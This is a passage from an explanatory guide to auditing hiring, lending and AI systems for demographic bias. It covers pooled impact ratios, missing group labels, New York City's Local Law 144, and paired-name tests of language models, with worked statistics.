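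The researchers found little adverse impact by sex alone, with 17 positions disadvantaging women and one disadvantaging men. They found more when they combined race and sex. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of that increase comes from the method, because the best group's rate tends to rise as an auditor compares more groups.

### How pooling hides disparities

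Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.71 for white applicants |
| Finance | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 0.71 for Black applicants |
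| Both jobs | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.00 |

The selection rates for each job fail the four-fifths rule, but the combined rates are equal. A Black applicant for a finance job does not benefit when the tool selects Black applicants for warehouse jobs at a higher rate.

Pooling can hide disparities even when they all run in the same direction. If a few positions have large gaps and many have none, the average gap will be small. Grouping positions by type of work isn't enough to prevent this. In computing and mathematical jobs, the pymetrics models gave Black applicants an overall ratio of 0.81, which passes, although one in six of the positions tested showed adverse impact against them.

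Pooling can also create a disparity that no single decision-maker produced. In the best-known case, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants to graduate study in 1973. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) found that most departments showed no such gap when examined separately. A larger share of the women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

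Auditors should calculate rates for each job first. They can then add up the shortfalls to measure the total effect, as Bommasani and colleagues did. If a job has too few applicants for a reliable test, auditors can combine it with other jobs that use the same model and cutoff, but they should report that choice.

Analyzing each job separately doesn't show whether the same person is rejected by several employers. Of the pymetrics applicants who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If the decisions had been independent and each position had rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been roughly 3%. Similar models presumably reject the same people repeatedly, and this can happen even when rejection rates are the same across racial groups.

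### Why an earlier audit found no problem

The pymetrics software had passed an outside audit before Bommasani and colleagues found these disparities. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit, which took place in the summer of 2020. Before receiving the findings, pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the audit team wrote that the company had not altered the methods or results.

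The team read the source code, so this was not a black-box audit. They confirmed that the code tested each model against the four-fifths rule before release, using a panel that typically contained more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each group. They also tried and failed to get a biased model past this check by feeding in manipulated data about a client's employees.

Both studies can be right, because Wilson and colleagues checked whether models met the rule on a panel of past players before release, while Bommasani and colleagues measured outcomes for actual applicants. The applicants for a particular job can differ from the panel. Wilson and colleagues raised this problem but were partly reassured by the company's statement that it retested live models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. They did not audit the retesting, and the later results suggest that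 it did not prevent every failure.

An employer who reads that a tool "passed an independent audit" should ask whose data the auditor used. Results from a vendor's panel are a reason to expect similar results elsewhere, but they can't replace figures from the employer's own applicants.

### When nobody recorded the group

Race was missing for about 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data, because some declined to answer and some employers did not let pymetrics ask. An auditor in this position can limit the analysis to the people who answered, calculate how much the missing answers could change the result, or infer those answers from other information.

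Self-reports are usually the most reliable labels, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Wilson and colleagues describe an internal study in which pymetrics compared its own survey with the demographic records of four clients. Across groups, people were more willing to disclose their race or sex to pymetrics than to the employer. This is mildly reassuring, but the study provided little information about people who disclosed these details to neither.

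Bommasani and colleagues expect that missing labels made them underestimate total adverse impact. They probably did underestimate the number of people affected, because they could not count Black applicants who didn't give their race and could not test positions where too few applicants gave theirs. But missing labels could either raise or lower the measured impact ratio at a given position.

The auditor can calculate how far people with no group label could shift a group's selection rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, suppose that all the unlabelled people belong to one group. If the system selected s of the group's n known members and x people have no label, the group's true rate lies between s/(n + x), if the system rejected all the unlabelled people, and (s + x)/(n + x), if it selected them all.

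Suppose 50 more people applied to the screener but did not state their group. Group B's selection rate could then be anywhere from 30% (90/300) to 47% (140/300). If group A's rate stays at 50%, the impact ratio could range from 0.60 to 0.93.

An auditor who knows the decisions for the unlabelled people can narrow this range. If the screener selected 20 of the 50, and all 50 belong to either A or B, the ratio must be between 0.61 and 0.88. It is lowest if the 20 selected people are all in group A and the 30 rejected people are all in group B, and highest if the groups are reversed. The auditor still can't tell whether the ratio is above 0.8, and should report that.

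The usual way to infer race in the United States is to combine a person's surname with their address. Census data show what share of people with a surname belong to each group, and how likely members of each group are to live in a given neighbourhood. Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or two to one, a probability of 67%. US regulators have used this method to examine consumer loans because lenders generally may not ask borrowers their race.

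Wrong guesses about group membership mix the groups together and usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true selection rates are 50% for white applicants and 36% for Black applicants, but a fifth of the people in each inferred group actually belong to the other. The measured rates become 47.2% and 38.8%. The impact ratio rises from 0.72 to 0.82, so the screener wrongly passes the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.80.

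The audit can also exaggerate the gap. The method identifies Black applicants most reliably when they live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. This exaggerates the gap if the screener penalises those neighbourhoods' postcodes, because the Black applicants the method misses will have done better than the ones it finds. An auditor who has self-reports for some applicants can compare them with the inferred labels to estimate both kinds of error. Bommasani and colleagues did not have applicants' names, so they relied on self-reports alone.

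### Running a labelled test set through a system

An auditor who can't get records of past decisions can sometimes generate new ones. The auditor assembles test cases whose groups and correct answers are known, submits them all to the system and compares error rates across groups. This is still an outcome audit, because the auditor does not alter any case.

The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Existing collections of faces contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so a program could do badly on darker skin and still achieve a high overall score. The researchers collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by sex and skin type. The programs made these shares of errors:

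| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program misclassified one in five darker-skinned women, which could not be seen from its overall accuracy of about 94%. Testing Face++ by sex alone or by skin type alone would have shown a problem, but not that nearly all its errors on darker-skinned people were on women.

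Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Two companies that the first audit had not covered had much higher rates, 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos. This is good evidence that public criticism led the named companies to improve. But the researchers used the same photographs both times, so the retest alone can't show how much the programs improved on other faces.

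An auditor can run the same test set through competing products and knows every correct answer. But posed portraits of politicians are easier to classify than most photographs, so error rates on them may not match those in ordinary use. Test sets for hiring tools are harder to build because nobody can label an invented applicant with the "correct" hiring decision. An auditor can still compare selection rates on such a set, but the rates will depend heavily on how qualified the auditor made the applicants in each group.

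### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, an employer there may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results online. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool.

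The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies the calculations. If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates a selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The summary must state how many people were missing a label for sex or for race or ethnicity. The rule sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with the law.

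The median can be a poor substitute for the employer's real cutoff. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group score above the median, but the top 200 scorers are 150 men and 50 women. The audit reports a ratio of 1.00 between women's and men's selection rates. If the employer interviews only those 200, the real ratio is 0.33.

The rule also lets tiny groups affect the results. Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In one of the city's worked examples, with 168 applicants, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor has to include them. Three of the four scored above the median, and this 75% rate ties for the highest. If one of those three had not scored above the median, the rate would have been 50%.

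In another of the city's examples, a vendor combines applicant records from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this blurs the distinctions between positions and even between employers. An employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own data to a shared audit, but the rule sets no minimum share. A company with serious disparities could therefore publish a reassuring ratio that comes mostly from other companies' applicants.

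Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. An employer can conclude that the law doesn't apply on the grounds that its recruiters give the tool's score no more weight than other criteria, and outsiders can't check whether that is true. Researchers therefore can't count the employers that fail to comply, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

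An employer that gets a bad result has a reason to keep it private, because publishing it could invite a discrimination lawsuit that would cost far more than the city's maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation per day. The published ratios are therefore probably better than the average across all audits.

Even so, when Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 53% of the 116 audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone.

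In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and a few audits were missing labels for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds on the impact ratios under the extreme assumption that every unlabelled person belonged to one group, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% under the milder assumption that unlabelled applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the labelled ones.

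Some audits had hardly any connection to real hiring. The law allows test data when an employer has too few past decisions, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will average about the same for every group, however biased the tool is. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which job the tool had screened for. They also found identical figures in reports from different companies, and think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably published results from the same underlying analyses.

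The state comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, whereas the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. Officials relied on public complaints to find violations, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department.

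The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It now has a new commissioner, more staff and a data analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. Stricter checks would catch missing and careless audits but would not fix the pooling or the median, both of which the city's rule allows.

### Colorado and the European Union

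Other jurisdictions have been slower to require testing. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required employers to assess high-risk systems for discrimination every year. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law relies on notices, explanations and human review, and does not require a bias audit.

The EU AI Act treats most hiring software as high-risk. It requires developers to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not prescribe an impact ratio. Under strict conditions, developers may process sensitive data such as race when they need it to detect bias. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027.

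### Why a gap does not identify its cause

A significant z rules out chance as a plausible explanation for a gap, but it leaves many others. Suppose the auditor of the résumé screener learns which applicants hold a professional certificate:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected |
|---|---|---|
| With certificate | 180 of 300 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Without certificate | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
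| All applicants | 200 of 400 (50%) | 90 of 250 (36%) |

The totals are the same as before, but the two groups' rates are now equal among people with the same qualification. The whole gap arises because 75% of group A hold the certificate, compared with 40% of group B.

If the work requires the certificate, the gap reflects a difference in qualifications, not a fault in the screener. If the work doesn't require it, the auditor has found the practice that causes the adverse impact.

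Auditors should also be careful about what they adjust for. If managers underrate group B, comparing only applicants with the same manager rating will hide the bias. A gap that remains after adjustment may still reflect a qualification that nobody recorded.

Selection rates also depend on who applies. Suppose the employer advertises widely among group B, and applications from the group rise from 250 to 500. Many of the new applicants are less experienced, and the screener selects 140 of the 500. Group B's selection rate falls from 36% to 28% and its impact ratio from 0.72 to 0.56, although 50 more of its applicants get interviews. Conversely, an employer could raise the ratio by discouraging weaker applicants from group B.

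The cause of the pymetrics disparities is similarly unclear. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that race was not an input to the models, but they found statistically significant differences in how racial groups played the games in between 17.5% and 33.4% of comparisons, depending on the test. Some gameplay features could therefore act as proxies for race. A client's choice of which employees the model should learn from could add to the disparities, as could differences between the people who applied to each position. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and could not determine whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

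## Changing one attribute at a time

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to rate 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district on a scale of 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants received a 5 more often than white applicants, but a 4 or higher less often. The cause of these gaps was also unclear, because the model might have been biased or the applicants might have differed in their qualifications.

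The researchers then ran a paired test. They made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and compared their ratings. Every version had the same qualifications, so differences between applicants could no longer explain a gap in the ratings.

### Preparing the pairs

The auditor starts with base cases that reveal nothing about the attribute, such as real cases with the revealing details removed. Gaebler and colleagues took out names, pronouns, colleges and references to a husband, a wife or an ethnic background. They then added a name, pronouns and a college, choosing the college at random so that it had no connection to race or sex.

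The auditor can also have a language model write the cases. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, recommends producing neutral résumés first and adding one attribute at a time in a separate step. Otherwise the model might give a woman's résumé slightly different skills as well as a different name. If a language model also scores the résumés, the paper recommends using one from a different family than the model that wrote them, because a model may give higher scores to text in its own style.

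Base cases should include some that the system could plausibly decide either way. If a screener rejects every applicant in the test, both members of each pair get the same result, even if the screener would be biased when judging stronger applicants. Yashwant and colleagues also include candidates who don't suit the job, to catch a system that promotes an unqualified person because of the attribute.

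A badly written case can hide a model's bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked four models to judge how much pain a patient was in. Their first version of each case included the patient's own rating, such as 9 out of 10, and two of the models repeated that number in every answer. The researchers removed the rating before the main test. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, found a related problem in an audit of eight AI platforms that people use to screen résumés. Several that looked relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. An auditor should therefore check that the system rates a strong candidate above a weak one before treating equal ratings as evidence of fairness.

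Next, the auditor chooses how to signal the attribute. A label such as "Black woman" is clear, but a name is closer to what a recruiter's software would normally receive. The auditor can check the signal by asking the system in a separate query what race and sex the person appears to be. In Gaebler and colleagues' test, the models usually gave the intended answer more than 90% of the time.

The auditor then creates the pairs, drawing at random from several names for each group, and keeps everything else identical. If the attribute is sex, the pronouns have to change with the name.

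The prompt and settings must also stay the same. An important setting is temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so its answers vary much less. At a higher temperature, the auditor can repeat each query or, if the provider allows it, use the same seed (the number that starts the random process) for both members of a pair. Each query should begin a new conversation so that the first member of a pair can't influence the answer about the second. The auditor should record the exact model version and, if several companies host the model, which one ran it.

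The auditor should save every answer in full, including refusals and answers that make no sense. Dropping them could hide bias if the system refused more often for one group. Young and Matthews got 70 unusable answers out of 58,080 and found no sign that these depended on the patient's race or sex.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

The auditor now counts the discordant pairs. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) published these counts for fourteen language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of résumés for entry-level jobs. The two résumés in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview, with the temperature set to zero.

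The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, produced these results:

| Decisions | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same decision for both applicants | 22,628 |
| "Yes" only for the white-named applicant (b) | 953 |
| "Yes" only for the Black-named applicant (c) | 443 |
| Total (n) | 24,024 |

The gap in selection rates depends only on the discordant pairs. If a is the number of pairs in which both applicants got a "yes", the white-named applicants' rate is (a + b)/n and the Black-named applicants' rate is (a + c)/n. The difference is (b − c)/n, which is 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

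McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the imbalance. If neither group of names had an advantage, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either applicant, like a coin toss. In 1,396 tosses, the number of heads would usually fall within about 37 of 698, so 953 is far too many. The test statistic, with a small correction because counts are whole numbers, is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

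Any value above 3.84 is statistically significant, and 186 rules out chance for practical purposes.

The auditor also needs an interval, to show how large the gap might be. A simple 95% interval for the gap is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n,

which gives 1.82 to 2.43 points. This formula treats the pairs as independent, but Gao and colleagues used each of 6,006 job advertisements for four pairs, and decisions about the same job may resemble one another. They therefore used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. They drew 6,006 advertisements at random, allowing repeats, recalculated the gap and did this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results also ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points, so the grouping made little difference here.

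Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. Google's Gemma-4-31B favoured the white-named applicant in 193 pairs and the Black-named one in 354, a gap of 0.67 percentage points. The two-sample z-test for an outcome audit, which ignores the pairing, gives a z of about 1.5, too small to rule out chance. McNemar's statistic is 47, equivalent to a z of nearly 7. Most of the variation in decisions comes from differences between jobs and applicants, which cancel out within a pair.

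If the system returns a number, such as a salary or a score, the auditor subtracts one member's number from the other's in each pair and averages the differences. If the system ranks applicants, the auditor can treat making the shortlist as the decision.

### What fourteen models did with the same résumés

Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models and found that only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured white-named applicants. Of the thirteen models released from 2024 on, nine significantly favoured Black-named applicants, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no detectable racial gap. Two of the nine gaps were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing fourteen models.

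They also compared men with women, using 48,048 pairs for each of thirteen models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, with 1,750 discordant pairs in their favour and 827 in women's. Ten of the other models favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two had no detectable gap. These are some of the results:

| Model | "Yes" only for white name | "Yes" only for Black name | Racial gap (white minus Black) | Gender gap (men minus women) |
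|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Most of these gaps are small by the standards of an outcome audit. GPT-3.5-turbo's output was "yes" for 91% of applicants, so the impact ratio for Black-named applicants was about 0.98, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Claude 3 Haiku is an exception. If its reported 25% callback rate is the average for both sexes, its callback rates were about 22% for men and 28% for women, which gives men an impact ratio of 0.79.

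The size of the gap is also a poor measure of how often the name affected the decision. GPT-5.4-mini had no detectable racial gap, yet changing the name changed its decision in 1,775 pairs, more than for GPT-3.5-turbo. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Some of these applicants were probably so close to the model's cutoff that any small change to the résumé would have changed the decision. Such cases are not racial bias, but an applicant who lost an interview this way would still have reason to complain.

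Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' later training, which shapes how models behave, first pushed the models past neutrality and then back towards it. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not test the training itself. GPT-oss-120b answered "yes" for 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test. Both tests used the same advertisements and prompt, so something besides the names probably changed between the two runs.

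### Earlier audits and other decisions

Audits from 2023 and 2024 had already found models favouring women and minorities. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, a model from their own company, Anthropic. They had a language model write 70 situations requiring a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole. "Yes" was always the better answer for the person. Filling in each situation with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races produced 9,450 prompts.

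The researchers recorded the probability p that the model gave to "yes" instead of counting changed decisions. They converted it into log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and compared each group's average with the average for a 60-year-old white man. A difference of 1.0 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. This method can detect bias that isn't strong enough to change an answer, but it works only if the provider reveals the probabilities.

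Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disadvantaged people over 60. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or that it should ignore demographic details, removed most of the difference while leaving its decisions broadly similar.

Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models in 2024. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men and minority applicants moderately higher than white ones, though the racial differences were smaller for Mistral's models. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern even when instructed to follow the EEOC's guidance, and even when the researchers replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

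This makes it less clear that the bias reversed after 2023. Claude 2.0 already favoured minorities that year. Gaebler and colleagues also tested a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, which favoured women and minorities for teaching jobs. The version Gao and colleagues tested favoured white men for entry-level corporate jobs. The version, the job or the prompt could explain the difference.

The direction of the bias can also depend on what the auditor asks the model to decide. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. On average, every model's estimates were higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In one comparison, GPT-4o-mini's estimates were $899 higher for men, although Gao and colleagues found that it selected women for callbacks more often.

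However, the two studies signalled sex differently. Keita and colleagues' male résumés also contained words such as "decisive", and the female ones words such as "empathetic". To separate the effects, they gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Three of four models still estimated higher salaries for men when the prompt described the model as a regular recruiter, but only one did when the prompt described it as a senior expert. The descriptive words therefore explained part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

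### Testing pain treatment

Doctors in the United States treat pain less often in Black and Hispanic patients than in white ones, so a model that learned from medical writing might do the same. Young and Matthews tested this in November 2026 with 17 models in 24 configurations, some with extended reasoning turned on or off. They used six cases of their own and 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier study.

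Each case appeared with eight patient identities, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. One set of prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and another suggested them through a name. For the 50 clinician-written cases, the models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10, decided whether to offer an opioid and chose a high or low dose. The researchers compared each answer with the answer for a white man with the same symptoms.

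None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician-written cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. Correcting separately for each model and outcome left six significant differences, all in favour of Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

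The evidence of equal treatment is strong for the pain ratings but weaker for the opioid offers. For the clinician-written cases, the researchers could rule out only differences larger than about 16 percentage points in how often the models offered an opioid. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on those cases also offered one to at least 95% of the white men, so they could not have offered one much more often to any other group.

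The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same white male patients, the share of answers recommending the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. A hospital's model could pass a bias audit and still prescribe far too much.

### What a name tells the system

Besides race and social class, a name can suggest age and nationality. A first name that was popular in the 1940s suggests an older applicant than one that became popular in the 1990s. Replacing Greg Baker with Wei Zhang changes the applicant's apparent race, but it may also suggest that he was born abroad. The title "Mrs." reveals that a woman is or has been married.

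Using several names per group prevents one unusual name from determining the result. In Young and Matthews's test, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate pain slightly higher for every other group than for white men, but nearly all the difference came from one of the two white men's names. Ratings for the other groups were on average 0.13 points higher than for Greg Baker but only 0.01 higher than for Todd Walsh. Keita and colleagues avoided this problem by using at least 670 different full names for each combination of race and sex.

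Using more names doesn't help if they all suggest the same other trait. If most of the Black names on a list also suggest a lower income, averaging results over a hundred of them still mixes the effects of race and class. The auditor can choose names from each group that people associate with similar incomes and ages, or state the applicant's age and citizenship in both versions.

A name may also be too weak a signal for the system to recognise, in which case a result of no bias is not very reassuring. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models to guess users' race and allowed "unknown" as an answer. GPT-5.2 answered "Black" 99% of the time when the prompt stated that the user was Black, but between 9% and 36% of the time, depending on the list of names, when the prompt contained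 only a first name. Gaebler and colleagues may have found much higher rates because they used full names that they had selected as especially strong signals.

Stating race outright solves this problem, but the model may then show less bias than it usually would. *What's in a Name?* (2024) points out that developers often add safeguards that limit explicit discussion of sensitive attributes. A model could respond carefully to the words "Black applicant" and still show bias when the applicant is named Jamal.

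Labels have often produced larger differences than names. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 favoured minority groups less when the prompt gave names instead of labels, and its preference for Black people was no longer statistically significant. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports less net bias with names than with labels for most of the models it tested. This could mean that the models overcorrected when given a label, or that they often failed to infer the group from the name.

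Tonneau and colleagues compared four kinds of signals (names, labels, dialect and earlier conversations) in 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. Three different lists of names had almost identical effects, but different kinds of signals often disagreed. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave clearly opposite racial gaps. An auditor who used only one kind of signal would have contradicted the majority about a third of the time.

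Auditors should therefore use more than one signal and report the results separately. An average could hide a bias against Black names if the system also favors people labeled "Black". The most useful signal is usually the one the system will receive in practice. A résumé screener will see many names and few statements of race, so a test of names should count for more.

### Can anyone change only race?

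Some scholars deny that race can change while everything else stays fixed. Race can affect where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them, so the idea of an applicant who is "the same person, but white" may not be coherent. Webster describes a similar argument by Drage and Mackereth, who object to companies' claims to have removed race and gender from hiring software. They argue that a company cannot delete race and gender from a file because these are systems of power that shape how employers see applicants.

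The objection also raises doubts about whether identical résumés deserve identical treatment. Suppose two applicants have the same grades, but one earned them at a badly funded school while facing discrimination. An employer might reasonably find that applicant's record more impressive. The paired test would count a preference for that applicant as bias.

The usual reply is that the test changes a name or a label, not anyone's race, and measures how the system responds. Tonneau and colleagues similarly describe apparent race and gender effects as responses to specific signals. If an employer's software rejects Jamal and accepts Greg with the same résumé, that difference is enough to give Jamal a complaint, whether or not a white version of him could exist.

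The reply works, but it limits what an auditor can conclude. A paired test on names measures how those names affect a particular decision, not the full effect of race on an applicant's chances. Much of that effect comes through schooling, work history and other details that the auditor deliberately keeps the same.

The objection is also useful when auditors design cases. If they put a white-sounding name on a résumé that lists the presidency of a Black engineers' society, the system may react to the odd combination. Gaebler and colleagues removed details that could contradict the new identity, which made their pairs cleaner but less like the applications that employers receive.

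### Scoring free text

Many AI systems write text instead of making a yes-or-no decision. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot to write reference letters for Daniel and Danielle, who have the same record. The letters will probably differ in dozens of ways, most of them unimportant. The auditor has to decide beforehand which differences matter, such as whether a letter mentions leadership. After marking each letter "yes" or "no" for leadership, the auditor can count discordant pairs and use McNemar's test as before.

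Counting words is the simplest method, but the words may come from the auditor's own prompt. Keita and colleagues asked models to explain their hiring recommendations and found that the models described women with more words for warmth and fewer for initiative. The difference shrank sharply when the researchers excluded the words they had put in the résumés.

Developers use paired prompts to test their own chatbots. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* reports a study of whether a user's name affects the answers, covering two genders, four racial and ethnic groups, 66 tasks and six models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us*, answer quality was consistent across groups, but stories sometimes contained stereotypes. Users with female-sounding names tended to get more female main characters and more emotional stories. The Decoder described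 the overall effect as very small and limited to older models or those without safety training. OpenAI acknowledged that the study mainly covered English and that a chatbot can learn about users from more than their names.

Political bias is harder to test because the two prompts have to ask for different things. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. One prompt might ask the model to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other to argue for the Republicans'. A grader checked whether the model helped equally with both, whether it acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused.

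The scores for equal help, which Anthropic calls even-handedness, were:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

These models are now at least a year old. The comparison was also not entirely equal, because Anthropic tested Claude with its usual background instructions, which tell it to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Equal help is also a debatable standard. If the evidence for one policy is much stronger, an accurate chatbot should write a more convincing case for it, and this test could count the difference as bias.

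OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a different test, which uses realistic, open-ended questions, measures several separate kinds of bias, and leaves out answers that rely on web searches. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 was less biased than OpenAI's earlier models. Anthropic accepts that there is no agreed definition of political bias, so the two companies' scores can't be compared directly.

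The grader may be biased too. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade all the answers, including Claude's own. As a check, it had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed 85% of the time. But when most answers pass, graders will often agree by chance. The six models' average score was about 90%, and two graders who each approved 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them.

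Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes approved pairs in which one answer was polite and neutral but avoided the request, while Claude marked such pairs down. An auditor who wants a reliable score should specify how to grade these pairs, then have people grade a sample to check whether the AI grader follows the instructions.

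For the reference letters, the auditor should replace both names with the same placeholder before grading, and use the same pronouns in both. If the grader compares letters side by side, the auditor should randomize their order. Otherwise, a grader that picks the first letter 60% of the time would appear to favor Daniel whenever his letter came first. The auditor can also give the grader 1,000 pairs of letters that are identical except for the name. If it rates Daniel's copy higher in 80 pairs, Danielle's higher in 20 and the rest equally, the grader itself is biased, and a gap of that size between the chatbot's real letters would not be evidence against the chatbot.

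## Finding indirect and unexpected biases

A paired test can only catch a bias that depends on the attribute the auditor changes. It misses a system that relies on a proxy for that attribute, as well as any bias the auditor didn't think to test for.

### A lender that never sees race

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and postcode. It approves applicants in the North postcode who earn at least $30,000 and applicants in the South postcode who earn at least $45,000. The auditor has the records of 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants. In both groups and both postcodes, 70% of applicants earn at least $30,000 and 40% earn at least $45,000, but 80% of the white applicants live in the North and 80% of the Black applicants live in the South.

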